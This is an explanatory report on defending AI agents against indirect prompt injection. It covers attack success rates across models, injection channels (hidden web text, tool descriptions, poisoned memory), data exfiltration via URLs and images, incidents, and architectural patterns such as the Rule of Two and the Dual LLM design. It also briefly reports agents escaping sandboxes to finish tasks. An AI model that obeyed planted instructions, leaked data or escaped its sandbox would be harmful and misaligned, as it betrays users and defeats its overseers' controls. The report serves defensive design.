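Attacks can reach a 95% success rate after up to 800 queries even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which the security company Gray Swan measured the success rate per attempt. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no sign of that action in the agent's final reply.

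Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called ordinary software tools were the easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen and mouse (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). All these figures are lower than they would be without the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in roughly half of those.

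If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and is almost certain to succeed within a hundred. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance is 5% after ten attempts, 39% after a hundred and 99% after a thousand. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so even a very low attack success rate may only delay the attacker. This is the main argument against relying on probabilistic defences.

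Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and using their average success rate makes the estimate too high. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if they were spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula gives at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13.

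A separate Gray Swan benchmark, with stronger attacks, shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A simple model in which 63% of cases are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune comes close to the reported rates, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them imply that an attacker who is free to choose a target should look for a vulnerable one, on which a hundred attempts nearly always suffice.

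But the 0.5% average understates the chances of an attacker who has already found a text that works, because that text is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One participant had the idea of presenting the whole exchange as a simulation, which yielded 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

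An attacker who writes to many people also has less reason to care whether the attempts succeed independently. If a text has a 0.5% chance of working on each of 10,000 users, the expected number of victims is 50, even if the outcomes are correlated. Correlation affects only how much the actual number is likely to differ from 50.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Their participants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact tool call to aim for, while a stranger sending an email usually would not have this information. But the researchers warn that an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even the low rates matter.

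### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones resist injections better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in outside content, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 0.21% failure rate, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success.

The attacks in this test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Based on the history of image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues had argued that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks keep improving during training. OpenAI's method meets that condition. But Astra trained against the same kind of attacker that later tested it, so the 99.79% result may not carry over to attackers with a different style.

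The system card also includes an outside test on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan competitions held earlier in 2026. Attackers had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test. The attack sets differ, so the two results can't be used to rank the models.

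Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared results across settings in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from February 2026. The table shows these results beside the more recent ones. A blank means the source gives no figure.

| Model | Setting | After one attempt | After repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | | 0% (200 attempts) | VentureBeat |
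| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | | 57.1% (200 attempts) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | | 5.5% (15 attempts) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | | 2.0% (15 attempts) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan test: coding, computer use and tools | | 27.0% (15 attempts) | OpenAI |
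| GPT-6 Astra | Same test as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards | | 8.5% (15 attempts) | OpenAI |

No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce that result by chance. Even so, this is a large change from a year earlier, when browser agents were among the most exposed.

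The Gray Swan attacks used on GPT-6 Astra come from competitions that ended months before its release, so none of them could have been revised against it. The 8.5% therefore measures how well old attacks work on a new model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. In their sample, no attack that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A collection made up largely of attacks on weaker models will therefore make a new, strong model look more resistant than it is.

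Another test in OpenAI's system card suggests that a model's measured resistance depends heavily on the test used. An agent with a browsing task came across a message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96% of GPT-Red's attacks, followed the posts 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never followed them.

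Automated attacks on the best models have become difficult, at least for outsiders. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful injections against frontier models. An attacking model that never succeeds receives no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. The paper names OpenAI's GPT-Red as one method that reportedly succeeds, but it is internal to the company. These results weaken the assumption that anyone with enough computing power can run Nasr and colleagues' loop until it works.

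People remain the other source of new attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its competition through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has also organised a three-week public bug bounty against agents as companies sell them. Such a bounty tests the model and its surrounding software together, against people who can adapt.

### A theorem about wrappers

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result for wrappers, which are defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Such a proof would show that an untested defence will break, which the failure of twelve others does not.

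Let X be the space of possible prompts, and let f(x) measure how badly the model behaves when given prompt x. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ and unsafe if f(x) is above it. The wrapper is a function D that turns each prompt x into another prompt, D(x). The theorem rules out any D with all three of these properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
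- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous and that both safe and unsafe prompts exist. It also assumes that X is connected (all in one piece) and Hausdorff (any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap).

A one-dimensional example shows the main idea of the proof. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But f(0.5) equals the threshold rather than being below it, so the wrapper is not complete. In the general case, the same reasoning shows that the wrapper has to let through a prompt on the edge of the safe region. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer.

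The failure that this theorem guarantees is slight. In the example, a wrapper could leave scores up to 0.5 unchanged and lower every higher score to 0.5. It would satisfy continuity and utility preservation, and no prompt would score above the threshold. A developer who set the threshold slightly lower than necessary could accept this.

Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger result, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold after rewriting, provided that f rises faster than ℓ(K + 1) in some direction from a boundary prompt that the wrapper leaves unchanged. K limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which f changes between a prompt and its rewrite. The one-dimensional example doesn't meet this condition, but Bhatt and colleagues report that two of the three language models they tested do.

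The assumptions exclude most defences in use. Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, so the space of prompts has gaps, which Bhatt and colleagues fill in mathematically. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete defence must rewrite some different prompts identically. That seems harmless, since a wrapper is meant to turn an attack into an ordinary safe prompt.

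Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, detectors that only block a text, filters on the model's output, human review and changes to the architecture. None of the ten prompt injection defences in the Nasr study fits the theorem neatly. The opening of Bhatt and colleagues' paper overstates the theorem's scope by listing input classifiers among the defences covered.

The general case against a complete defence still rests on the argument that a language model processes instructions and data in the same way. That is a good reason for doubt, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. But the argument doesn't prove that a complete defence is impossible or show how far training can reduce the failure rate.

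### What the argument establishes

A defender could object that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers too much access. The search program could query the defended agent hundreds of times, and in the tests of detectors it also received the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails the Project X agent sees neither the agent's reasoning nor any score, and may never learn whether the email worked.

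Attackers often don't need a large query budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Anyone can also subscribe to a commercial agent, set up a mailbox like the victim's and refine the email there, so that the victim's agent receives only the finished version.

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, but one may raise an alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, triggers an alarm with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed, and that the first alarm shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is at most p/(p + d), however many attempts the attacker plans. With p at 0.5% and d at 50%, that is about 1%. This is a reason to keep detectors, even ones that a determined attacker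 can beat.

This defence works best against crude attacks. An attacker who has practised against the detector will set it off less often. If the detection rate d falls to 5%, the attacker's chance of success rises to 9%. The attacker may also switch to a new sender address after each alarm, in which case the original formula applies again.

Low failure rates are still useful, but whether they are low enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. An agent that summarises public news can tolerate a successful injection every few hundred attacks. For an agent that can move a company's money, a 0.21% failure rate is a poor guarantee, particularly since it was measured on attacks that the model's developer chose. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their competition and recommend controls outside the model in addition to better training.

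Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. They explain that their search for attacks would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios, because the injected text could not alter the plan. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

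## Treating every input as a way in

A designer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and work out what the attacker could do next. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares this to a change in corporate security about a decade ago, when teams stopped expecting to keep all malicious software off their machines and began limiting what an infected machine could reach. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must check before anything runs.

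An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the attacker's text enters the agent's context, the agent has access to something worth stealing, and the data has a way out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft, even if the attacker fully controls the model, but finding every path that meets all three is hard.

### How an attacker's text gets in

Email and web pages are the most obvious channels, because anyone can write to them. Planted instructions don't have to be visible to people. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background, and the agent read them like any other text. McKerchar cites a Google study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempts at data theft. Malicious ones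 rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Attackers can also plant instructions in files. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding agent to find popular Python projects and set one up. The project's introductory file contains an instruction to download and run a program, and an agent with command-line access may follow it. Other tool results can be just as risky. For example, a stranger may have filled in some fields of a company's internal customer database through a web form.

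Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect tools from different suppliers. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious MCP suppliers that hide instructions in their tools' descriptions. The usual threat model treats these descriptions as trusted, which is reasonable only if the developer wrote or checked them. Descriptions are also in the agent's context from the start, so a malicious one can influence a task even if the agent never uses that tool.

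Some agents keep a memory, which the software loads into the context of later sessions. A web page that an agent reads today can leave a false entry in that memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which plants such entries just by sending the agent queries and succeeds 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the planted entries later cause harm.

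Configuration files can contain standing instructions and may determine which tools the agent has. If an agent can edit its own configuration, one successful injection could therefore permanently remove its protections. McKerchar recommends that the agent only propose configuration changes, and that a person review them before they take effect.

The last channel is other agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a team of agents in which one checks whether documents comply with regulations. A planted instruction makes that agent approve everything. The coordinating agent accepts the approval and passes it on without seeing the attacker's text. A filter that checks only what enters the system from outside would not inspect this internal message.

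These channels differ in how long an attack lasts. McKerchar separates injections that end with the session from those that survive in memory, those that pass directly to another agent, and those that spread through a shared database. Tests mostly cover the first kind. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Low attack success rates on single tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if its memory persists between sessions.

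### The lethal trifecta

With so many ways in, it helps to know which combinations of abilities are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data

An agent that reads outside content, has access to private data and can send messages can follow an attacker's instruction to collect that data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three abilities at once. The Project X assistant has all three, since it searches a private mailbox, reads mail from outsiders and can send messages.

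Private data and untrusted content are fairly easy to recognise, but the ways data can leave are much harder to list. Any tool that makes web requests can send data out in the address it requests, and so can an image that the user's software loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Rall and colleagues used only a tool for fetching web pages to extract a secret from a company knowledge base that their agent could search. When a user asked for a summary of a blog post, hidden text in the post directed the agent to look up the secret and request a web address containing it from the attacker's server, which recorded the request.

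They tried many disguised versions of this attack, each once per model. The success rate ranged from 72.4% on xAI's Grok 4 to 0% on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. But the exit is a property of the tool, so a better model would not remove it.

Willison notes that when researchers report such attacks, vendors usually respond quickly by blocking the route used to send data out. This protects users of that product, but a user who adds another tool may open a new route that no vendor has checked.

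The trifecta permits any agent with only two of the three abilities, so it misses attacks that do damage without stealing data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' email and can delete records from a private database passes the test if it cannot send data out, but an attacker could still use it to wipe the database.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. It borrows its form from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that rule dates from 2019 and allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

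- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a record or paying a bill. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, by which Meta means human approval or another reliable check.

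Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The table lists Meta's three ways to make the bot comply and adds an example of a risk that remains with each.

| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Take over a trusted sender's account, or write something that the sender forwards |
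| A and C | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data or systems | Use it to send spam |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | Put false statements in the mail it drafts |

Meta says the rule leaves some problems unsolved, including spam, mistakes by the agent and misinformation in its replies. It also warns that a user may approve a harmful action without checking it.

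The rule applies to a whole session, but an agent may change its combination of properties partway through. For example, it could first browse the web (A and C), then disable outside communication and open internal systems (A and B). Text from the web stays in the context after the switch, so outside communication has to stay off until the session ends.

An agent's memory persists even when a new session clears its context. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday and saves a note that an attacker has influenced. On Tuesday it loads the note, opens private files and sends email. Each session seems to have only two of the three properties, but Tuesday's has all three because the note is untrusted content. Memory written while reading untrusted content therefore has to count as untrusted.

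Both rules help spot a dangerous design early. They are less useful for showing that a design is safe, because someone must first decide whether a property is really absent. For example, a designer who overlooks one way for data to leave the system will count two properties when there are three.

### Finding the exits with an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from a harm and works backwards through what an attacker would need to do to cause it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a memory.

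In one hypothetical case, a developer runs an online booking platform alone. The developer gives an AI agent orders through Telegram and lets it answer customers' email and query the platform's live database. A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' personal data.

Two things must happen for this to succeed. The email must manipulate the model, and the data must get out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each as low, moderate or high. If several methods would achieve the same step, they use the rating of the likeliest one, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. With the ratings written as 1, 2 and 3, their risk score works out as:

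Risk = I × min(M, E)

Here, I is the impact, M is the highest likelihood among the ways to manipulate the model, and E is the highest likelihood among the ways to get data out. The smaller of M and E counts because the attack needs both steps.

In OpenClaw's default configuration all three are high, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum. Van hamme and colleagues then ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox had no network access, so a command could no longer upload the customer data, but the risk stayed at 9.

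OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the hijacked agent could still email the data to the attacker. It could also put the data in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the developer's Telegram app would request that address automatically. A link would work less reliably because the developer would have to click it. Closing one exit lowers that exit's rating, but E is the highest rating among all the exits.

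Adding an allow-list of email recipients and a filter that removed or rewrote web addresses carrying data in the agent's replies reduced E to low. The risk fell to 3 × 1 = 3, the lowest possible score for a high-impact harm. M remained high throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

These scores are expert judgements, not results from attacking the system, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of attacks would fail. The finding about the sandbox is more reliable than the scores because it depends only on which tools run inside the sandbox.

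Two other cases in the study involve no theft. In one, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that makes the agent run a database query so large that the booking platform stops working. In the other, which involves no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a command that cancels the paid ones too.

A sandbox helps in neither case, because the agent has to reach the database to do its job. Limits on query time and cost reduce the first risk from 9 to 3, and read-only database access reduces the second from 6 to 3. The second risk shows that some architectural defences are worth having even if prompt injection disappears.

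### Every path in the Project X assistant

The same exercise works for the Project X assistant. Suppose that, like many general-purpose assistants, it can also browse the web, run shell commands, use added tools and keep a memory. The table lists the main paths and a control that blocks each.

| Way in | Permission abused | Exit or damage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email | Searching and sending mail | Private mail goes to the attacker | Allow-list: mail goes only to the manager |
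| Outsider's email | Searching mail, writing the summary | The manager's mail program loads an image whose address contains private text | Output filter: no images or links in the summary |
| Web page | Searching mail, fetching pages | The agent requests an address that contains private text | Limits on outgoing traffic: no addresses that the agent has composed |
| Attached file | Running shell commands | A command uploads files | Sandbox without network access |
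| Description of an added tool | Searching mail, calling that tool | Private text goes to the tool's supplier | Narrower permissions: only reviewed tools |
| Stored memory | Whatever a later task allows | Any exit that task has | Narrower permissions: no saving to memory while reading outside mail |
| Outsider's email | Deleting mail | Lost messages | Narrower permissions: read-only access to the mailbox |
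| Outsider's email | Writing the summary | The manager receives a false progress report | None of these controls |

The easiest control is least privilege, which means removing permissions the task does not need. To summarise the emails and send the result, the assistant needs to search the mailbox and write to one person. It does not need the web, a shell, added tools or a memory, and removing these closes four of the eight paths. Read-only access to the mailbox closes another, and the allow-list and output filter close two more.

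An attacker can still cause a false report because the assistant must be able to summarise emails from outsiders. A reader who knows that the summary draws on those emails can at least check it against other sources.

### What each control leaves open

Agents often have a sandbox that is switched off. McKerchar notes that OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both require the user to turn it on, and that agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they could not complete a task inside one. Even a sandbox the agent cannot escape does not remove the permissions the agent legitimately has. An agent with a password and internet access can leak the password from inside the sandbox.

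One defence is to keep passwords away from the agent. The agent calls a tool by name, and a separate program adds the password and returns only the result. This fails if the agent can choose the destination, since an attacker could have the program send the password to the wrong server. McKerchar therefore suggests fixing the request in advance, including the destination, so that the agent only chooses which tool to call and fills in a few values. The agent then can't leak the password, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the tool, for example by requesting a refund from a tool that issues them.

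A strict allow-list blocks outgoing traffic to every destination except the approved ones. Looser measures look for unusually large uploads, strings that resemble passwords, or connections to newly registered websites. Companies often already have the equipment for these looser measures, but the measures depend on recognising suspicious traffic, so an attacker who sends a small amount of ordinary-looking text to an established website may get past them.

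Even a strict allow-list can fail to protect private data, because an attacker may also have access to an approved destination. For example, anyone can read the public pages of a code-hosting site, so an agent that can publish there can leak private data without contacting any other site. The list has to restrict what the agent may do at each destination, as well as which destinations it may contact.

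### A test of several controls together

At a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Paul and Nandy reported that combining four such defences cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

Paul and Nandy's system had six agents that analysed financial documents. One coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy defined 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 texts for each. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. They ran everything on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three success rates. At first, the only protection was a set of instructions in the system prompts.

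The first defence gave each message between agents a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents had contributed to it. The second checked the format and length of each message and used a classifier to look for instructions. The third gave each agent only the tools for its role. The fourth monitored communication for unusual patterns. The table gives success rates for each type of attack.

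| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Message checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The final figure of 4.2% doesn't match this table. With each type weighted by its number of attacks, the first row averages 31.2%, as reported, but the last row averages 3.2%. Paul and Nandy don't explain the difference.

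A larger problem is that two of the four defences, the message checks and the monitoring, are partly or wholly detectors. Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts to get past the system prompts, but not to get past the four defences. Nasr and colleagues' experience with detectors suggests that attacks adapted to the defences would succeed much more often, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge this possibility.

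The result for signatures is also hard to interpret. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can sign a poisoned message with its own valid key. The record of contributors might help the receiving agent, though the test does not separate its effect from the signature's.

Limiting tools is the clearest architectural defence of the four. On its own, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 31% to about 26%, but Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Attacks can still succeed because a hijacked agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have or by passing on a false result. Least privilege limits how much damage an attack can do, which the attack success rate does not measure.

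The defences added about 5% to the running time. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical run, about 29% of runs would contain at least one false alarm.

### Incidents

In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could steal private code through the official MCP tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. As Willison describes the attack, anyone could file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project. An agent that read the issue could also open the user's private projects and then publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). A single tool supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Limiting the agent to one project at a time would have helped. Blocking traffic to every other site would not have, because the data left through GitHub itself.

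Later that year, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. According to Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the attacker's text was in type one pixel high on a web page that posed as a guide to connecting two pieces of software. The text led Google's Gemini model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace. A second agent, which controlled a browser, then sent them to the attacker by visiting the attacker's site. Limiting which sites the browser could visit would have blocked this path, as would keeping the passwords out of the workspace.

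Both were demonstrations. McKerchar knows of no disaster at a large company caused by prompt injection and calls the threat "still mostly theory", meaning that the best-known cases come from researchers.

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using an internal AI tool. According to Binance's account, reported by Muncaster (2026) in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attackers approached a Binance engineer in September with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding test containing malware onto his work computer. On 20 October, they used his computer to reach the AI tool and, through it, compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used credentials stolen from one of these colleagues to run the script that emptied the wallets.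 Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the first 233 million units of the currency XRP left within four minutes.

The attackers already controlled an employee's computer and could use the AI tool through it. Binance's account doesn't mention any text planted for the tool to read, so this was not a known case of prompt injection. A detector that looks for strangers' instructions would have helped little, because the requests came through a trusted machine. Narrower permissions might have helped, since a tool that one engineer can use should not normally give access to other people's computers. Binance has not explained how the tool made this possible, but it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

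### What the agent loses

One objection to these limits is that people want agents because they can read widely, use private information and act on it. McKerchar, who argues for strict limits, accepts that a useful agent often has to be exposed to the trifecta, and that companies have seen trials fail because the agent could do too little. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter in which a model chose the agent's tools in advance, and the agent completed almost no tasks.

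That test shows the problems that badly chosen permissions cause. For a task that someone repeats every week, such as the Project X summary, a person can set the permissions once and correct them if something fails. The assistant can still do that task when it can write only to the manager. Permissions can also vary by task, so the same user could run one session that browses the web without access to private data and another that reads the mailbox without access to the web. The two sessions must not pass untrusted text to each other through memory.

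Other limits take away useful abilities. With read-only access to the database, OpenClaw could not make the mistake with the paid bookings, but it also could not cancel the unpaid ones, which is what the developer wanted. For this case, Van hamme and colleagues offer the option of having the database hold the change until a person confirms it. Restricting a research agent's outgoing traffic causes a similar problem, because the sites it will need can't be known beforehand. Meta's answer is to let the agent browse freely but keep private data away from it, which works until the user wants research that draws on private documents.

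Each new tool or website also adds work for whoever maintains the lists. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and cloud accounts, and controlling the rest more loosely. This is a sensible way to begin, but any private data the agent can read can still leak through the loosely controlled connections.

Some jobs need all three abilities at once. An agent that answers strangers' email from a private mailbox has to read untrusted content, use private data and write to people who aren't on any approved list. Meta concedes that its rule fits such work poorly when the agent runs in the background without anyone to approve each step. The designer must then accept the risk, give up some of the automation, or find a way for the agent to use the strangers' text without that text determining its actions.

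## Keeping untrusted content away from the part that chooses actions

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The agent's output should also not cause harm later, for example through a link that leaks private data.

The principle restricts which text reaches the model that chooses actions, and what the agent can do after reading that text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for applying this principle. Each blocks some attacks but also rules out some useful tasks.

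### Choosing the actions first

The action-selector pattern keeps outside content away from the model altogether. The model translates the user's request into an action from a fixed list, software carries out the action, and the result goes straight to the user. A shop's chatbot might be able to do little more than fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. An instruction planted in an order record has no effect because the model never sees the record. An attacker who tampers with the request can only trigger another action on the list. The drawback is that the model can't do anything with the results, so the Project X agent could find the emails but not summarise them.

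Plan-then-execute lets the model use tool results, but only after it has decided which tools to call. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before it reads the calendar, the model writes a plan to read today's entries and then send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. The software runs the first step, the model writes the body from the entries, and the software sends the email.

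Suppose an outsider sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward private mail to another address. The model may try to obey, but the plan already fixes the recipient and has no step that searches the mailbox. The outsider can still falsify the message body, so John Doe might receive a made-up schedule or a request in the user's name to approve a payment.

The protection is weaker when the plan leaves more undecided. If the user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must work out the recipients from past mail and meetings, so an attacker may be able to influence the list. Replying to an attacker's email is riskier still, because the plan includes searching the mailbox and writing to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could change what the assistant searches for and hide the results in the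 reply in invisible characters.

Software also has to enforce the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that a model given a plan in its prompt doesn't necessarily follow the plan's structure. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step. An agent calculating a total, for instance, should have a calculator but no access to email, even if the next step is to email the total.

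Plan-then-execute is poorly suited to tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent just found, and it handles unexpected errors badly. Del Rosario and colleagues describe agents that make a new plan when a step fails, but if the planner reads the failed tool's output first, an attacker's text in that output can influence every remaining action.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list of steps. For the schedule, the program would read the calendar, have a second model without tools format the entries, and email the result to John Doe. A program can repeat a step for any number of files, or do different things depending on what it finds. An attacker still can't add a step, but can falsify the data the program uses. If the program uses that data to choose between two actions, the attacker may be able to control the choice. The model also has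 to foresee every situation the program will encounter.

### Passing on text without reading it

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes requests and results between them. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any time.

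The privileged model handles untrusted text through symbolic variables, which are names that stand for text it can't see. The schedule request would go like this:

1. The privileged model requests today's calendar. The controller fetches the entries, stores them as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a short message based on $VAR1. The controller sends the actual entries to the quarantined model and stores its reply as $VAR2.
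3. The privileged model requests an email to John Doe with $VAR2 as the body. The controller replaces the name with the stored text and sends the email.

The instruction in the calendar invitation reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The outsider can still falsify the message, because the controller sends whatever the quarantined model wrote. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such agents, likewise concludes that the split stops injected tool calls but doesn't keep injected content out of the values that the plan uses.

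The privileged model in this design reads no untrusted content, so it can choose one step at a time instead of following a fixed plan. But a variable can also hold a recipient. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model sends a message to that address without seeing it. An attacker who controls the text can therefore choose where the message goes. The schedule is safe from this attack only if John Doe's address comes from the user or a trusted address book. If the assistant had to look for the address in old emails, an outsider could supply a different one.

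The privileged model also can't base a decision on text it doesn't receive. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that the answer is in the set. The privileged model could then receive the label "complaint" for an email, for example, but not a description of what the complaint is about.

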